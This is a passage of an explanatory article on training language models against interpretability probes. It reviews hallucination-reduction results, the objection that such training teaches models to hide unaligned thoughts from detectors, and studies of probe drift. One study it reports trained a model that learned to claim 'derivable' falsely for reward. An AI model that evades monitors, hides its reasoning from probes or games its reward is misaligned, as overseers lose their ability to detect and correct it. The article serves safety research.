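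A large part of the 35 points doesn't depend on training the policy. Goodfire reports that inserting corrections from the original Gemma already gave a reduction of 24.9 points. A correction early in an answer keeps the model from building on the error, and may make it more cautious generally. With the monitor and inserted corrections, the original Gemma's total reduction was comparable to the 31% that the trained policy achieved without inserted corrections. Monitoring and prompting alone could therefore provide roughly half of the 58%.

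The monitor also limits what the system can fix. It caught 56% of the policy's hallucinations. Of those, the policy corrected 22%, retracted 36% and handled 42% badly.

The features contained more information than the model could express in words. Prasad and colleagues generated 256 replies per error with the untrained Gemma, then selected among them using either the reward probes or Gemma's own written ratings from 1 to 10. Selecting with the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. Xie and colleagues also found that probes outperformed written verdicts in their small judges.

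Training had few visible side effects. Most benchmark scores moved by a point or less, although MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. In rare cases, repeated insertions pushed an answer so far from ordinary text that it broke down. A more general limitation is that Gemini both labeled the training data and graded the results, as GPT-4o did in Xie and colleagues' experiments, although Prasad and colleagues checked many of the labels by hand.

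They also tested whether the reward probes still worked on the trained policy's own hidden states. In best-of-32 selection, the probes chose about equally well whether they read the policy or the frozen copy. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep using the probes without storing a second model, though it comes from one training run. It doesn't show whether training needed the frozen copy, because the copy supplied the reward throughout that run. Testing that would require a second run in which the reward probes read the policy being trained.

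### The objection to training on a detector

Eliezer Yudkowsky stated the main objection to such methods in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He argued that training a model against a detector of unaligned thoughts selects partly for aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned ones that the detector misses, and so makes the model's thoughts harder to interpret.

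Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, gave the practice its popular name, "the most forbidden technique", in 2025. Mowshowitz argued that developers should train only on a model's outputs. They need their tools for reading its internals to detect misbehavior, and training on those tools makes them less reliable.

The objection applies more strongly to some designs in the table above than to others. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire accepts that naively backpropagating through a probe makes the probe less effective and leaves the behavior in place. It reports that RLFR's frozen copy kept working through billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. It also proposes using one set of interpretability techniques for training and another for testing, which would answer Mowshowitz's concern if the two sets don't fail together.

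Goodfire's larger plan is to choose what a model learns from each example. Suppose the training data consists of math solutions written in the voice of a pirate. The gradient then strengthens features for both math and pirate speech. Developers could split the gradient into these parts, keep the math and discard the rest. Goodfire says that simply projecting the pirate directions out of the gradient fails, because fitting the data still requires pirate speech and the model learns it another way. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues did succeed by removing a direction from every gradient, probably because their medical task didn't require the broad misalignment they wanted to avoid.

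In February 2026, a forum question titled *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* asked whether Goodfire was managing the risks properly. One commenter replied that splitting the gradient helps only if developers can correctly interpret every part of it, and that because they can't, the pressure moves to the parts they don't understand.

Researchers who favor more work in this area point out that all alignment training optimizes some imperfect measure of what developers want. Developers routinely optimize measures of behavior, and these researchers see no reason in principle why measures of internal features must be worse. Some goals may be easier to state in terms of features, such as having a model act well for the right reason rather than only because it noticed a test. The researchers agree that losing interpretability as an independent test would be a serious problem. But they note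 that nobody has yet shown interpretability to be a dependable test, and that experiments on small models could measure how much this training damages it.

By July 2026, part of the forum debate had turned to when such training is acceptable. The clearest condition to emerge was that some measures should be kept out of training, and that these should fail in different ways from the measure used in it. On this view, training on one probe may make that probe unreliable, but the main danger is training on every reliable measure and leaving none for checking. How strongly the failures of different probes are correlated is still an open empirical question. Probes fitted to the same hidden states and similar labels may share errors, as reward models with a common backbone did in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

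### Separating beliefs from desires

In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like approaches to AI, agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about ordinary language models but defends one kind of design that they don't consider.

People feel bad when they see a friend suffer, and also when they only believe that a distant friend is suffering. Byrnes argues that some innate reward in the brain must therefore respond to a belief, which is an internal state of a learned model of the world. In this sense, he says, the brain already trains on its own internals, and compassion mostly survives this training.

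Byrnes thinks this works because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them differently. Beliefs change when predictions fail, while desires change in response to reward. Byrnes simplifies desires to a linear function that scores how good a thought or plan is. If a detector reads the beliefs and its output changes the reward, the reward updates only the desires, so no gradient from the detector reaches the states it reads. A language model lacks this separation because reinforcement learning normally updates the same weights that store what the model knows.

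In a correction added on 13 February 2026, Byrnes called this account oversimplified. The reward can't directly create a deceptive plan that escapes the detector. But if such a plan already exists among the beliefs and the system happens to follow it, the reward will make the system follow it more often. Byrnes still considers the design much less obviously doomed than the same training applied to a language model, but doesn't claim that it would make a superintelligent system safe. Human social instincts, which inspired the design, often fail too.

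A commenter on the essay suggested that *gradient routing* might create this separation in a neural network. Gradient routing controls which weights a training signal can update. Developers would use the probe's reward to update only the weights responsible for desires, and train the weights responsible for beliefs in other ways. The commenter noted that nobody knows whether a capable network has such distinct sets of weights, or whether developers would have to build them in during pretraining.

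Suppose the probe reads layer 20, and training on the reward updates only the layers after it. The first 20 layers then compute the same hidden states for a given text throughout training, so the probe's score for that text can't change. This gives the same guarantee as RLFR's frozen copy without a second network. But the probe can't detect changes in the later layers, except through the text they produce. There is also no guarantee that a language model's beliefs are in its early layers and its desires in the later ones.

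### A small test on toxicity

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) compared two ways of training on a probe. They had Gemma-3-1B, a small model without alignment training, respond to toxic comments from an online discussion dataset. A text classifier labeled the responses as toxic or not, and they trained linear probes to predict those labels from the model's hidden states.

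For the DPO runs, the starting model wrote five responses to each prompt. The response with the lowest probe score for toxicity became the chosen one, and the one with the highest became the rejected one. The probe scored the starting model's hidden states before DPO began, so the scores stayed fixed, much like those from RLFR's frozen copy. A baseline used the text classifier to pick the pairs instead.

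For the supervised runs, they trained the model on the toxic comments themselves and added the probe's estimate of toxicity to the loss. A developer might do this to train a model on unfiltered data without making it more toxic. In these runs, the gradient did pass through the probe.

The table shows the percentage of toxic responses and how well two kinds of probe could still detect toxicity after training. Held-out probes were fitted to the starting model but were not used to train it. Refitted probes were fitted to the trained model.

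| Training | Toxic responses | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs from the text classifier | 11 | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, pairs from one probe | 14 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, pairs from ten probes | 15 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Supervised, no probe | 38 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, one probe in the loss | 35 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, ten probes in the loss | 35 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

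Before training, 22% to 23% of the model's responses were toxic. DPO with probes lowered this rate almost as much as DPO with the classifier, and the probes detected toxicity better after it than after DPO with the classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO on the probe's pairs encourages the model to keep the features that distinguish the texts in each pair. This explanation is plausible but not compelling, because the DPO loss in both versions contains only pairs of texts, not the probe.

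Chance may explain much of the difference. Each condition had one training run, and the toxicity rates come from 100 prompts, so 11% and 14% differ by three responses. The supervised penalty's effect is just as small, a drop from 38% to 35%. After training, the single probe in the loss had an AUC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 for the training probes when the loss contained no probe. Its scores fell overall but kept nearly the same order, so it could still rank responses almost as well.

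Toxicity is also an easy case because a classifier can recognize it from the text alone, without a probe. Wehner and Fritz say they can't tell whether probe-based DPO removed the toxic processing or left it in place while the model wrote milder text. That difference would be crucial for deception, where probes would be most useful.

### Does a frozen probe stay valid?

A probe can also lose accuracy when nobody trains against it, because training for another purpose changes the hidden states. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, measured this in public checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, saved during reinforcement learning on writing code. Their prompts assigned a word to each of several others, such as "balance" to "lock", and later asked for one of the assigned words. The probe had to read the right word from the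 hidden state.

The accuracy of a probe fitted before reinforcement learning fell from 0.864 to 0.714. The accuracy of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. The other half could be because the model represented the assignments less clearly, or because a linear probe could read them less well. This probe detects information stated in the prompt, not whether a claim is true, so probes for honesty or factual accuracy might drift more or less.

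Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied a property closer to honesty. Their 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had to say whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. Training rewarded the answer "derivable" even without a valid proof, and under some settings the model learned to give that answer when it was false. They then tested ten of these models with a probe they had fitted before reinforcement learning. The probe still ranked derivable cases above underivable ones, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99, but at its original cutoff it classified 55% to 98% of the underivable cases as derivable.

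Both can be true. Suppose underivable cases originally score −2 and derivable ones 2, with the cutoff at 0. If training moves these scores to 1 and 3, the ranking is still perfect, but every case is now above the cutoff. A monitor that raises an alarm at a fixed score would fail. A reward that only compares responses to the same prompt would be less affected, because an equal increase in all their scores cancels out.

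Prasad and colleagues also tested their reward probes on ranking, since best-of-32 selection depends only on the order of the scores. But their monitor uses a fixed cutoff of 0.7. When they ran it on the trained policy's hidden states, 85% to 88% of the claims it flagged were hallucinations, and it caught 56% to 61% of all hallucinations. They did not run the same test on the original model's hidden states, so we can't tell from these figures whether training changed how well the cutoff works.

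*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports the broadest measurements, covering 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer and update. Duan fitted linear probes for four properties to two chat models, then changed the models and tested the probes again. Storing the weights at lower precision hardly affected the probes. After LoRA fine-tuning, their AUC dropped by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases and was below 0.70 in 14%.

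How much a probe degraded depended heavily on what it detected. Across all updates, including harmless ones, AUC dropped by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, but in only 8% for probes related to refusing unsafe requests. The refusal probes stayed fairly stable even when the fine-tuning was about refusals, so training a behavior doesn't necessarily degrade the probe for it.

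Probes refitted to the updated models regained most of the lost accuracy, which suggests that fine-tuning had moved the features without erasing them. Duan also tested a repair that requires no new labels, realigning the new hidden states with the old ones, and it worked in all 111 of the degraded cases selected for the test.

None of Duan's updates optimized a model against a probe. The problem is harder when the reward probe reads the model being trained, because refitting the probe during training corrects for drift but also optimizes the model against each new version of the probe. Some researchers expect that repeated refitting could eventually produce models whose features no simple probe can read, and consider it riskier than training on one fixed probe. Developers using RLFR don't face this choice during training, because its probes read a frozen copy of the model, which never drifts.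 They would still have to revalidate the probes before using them to monitor the trained policy.
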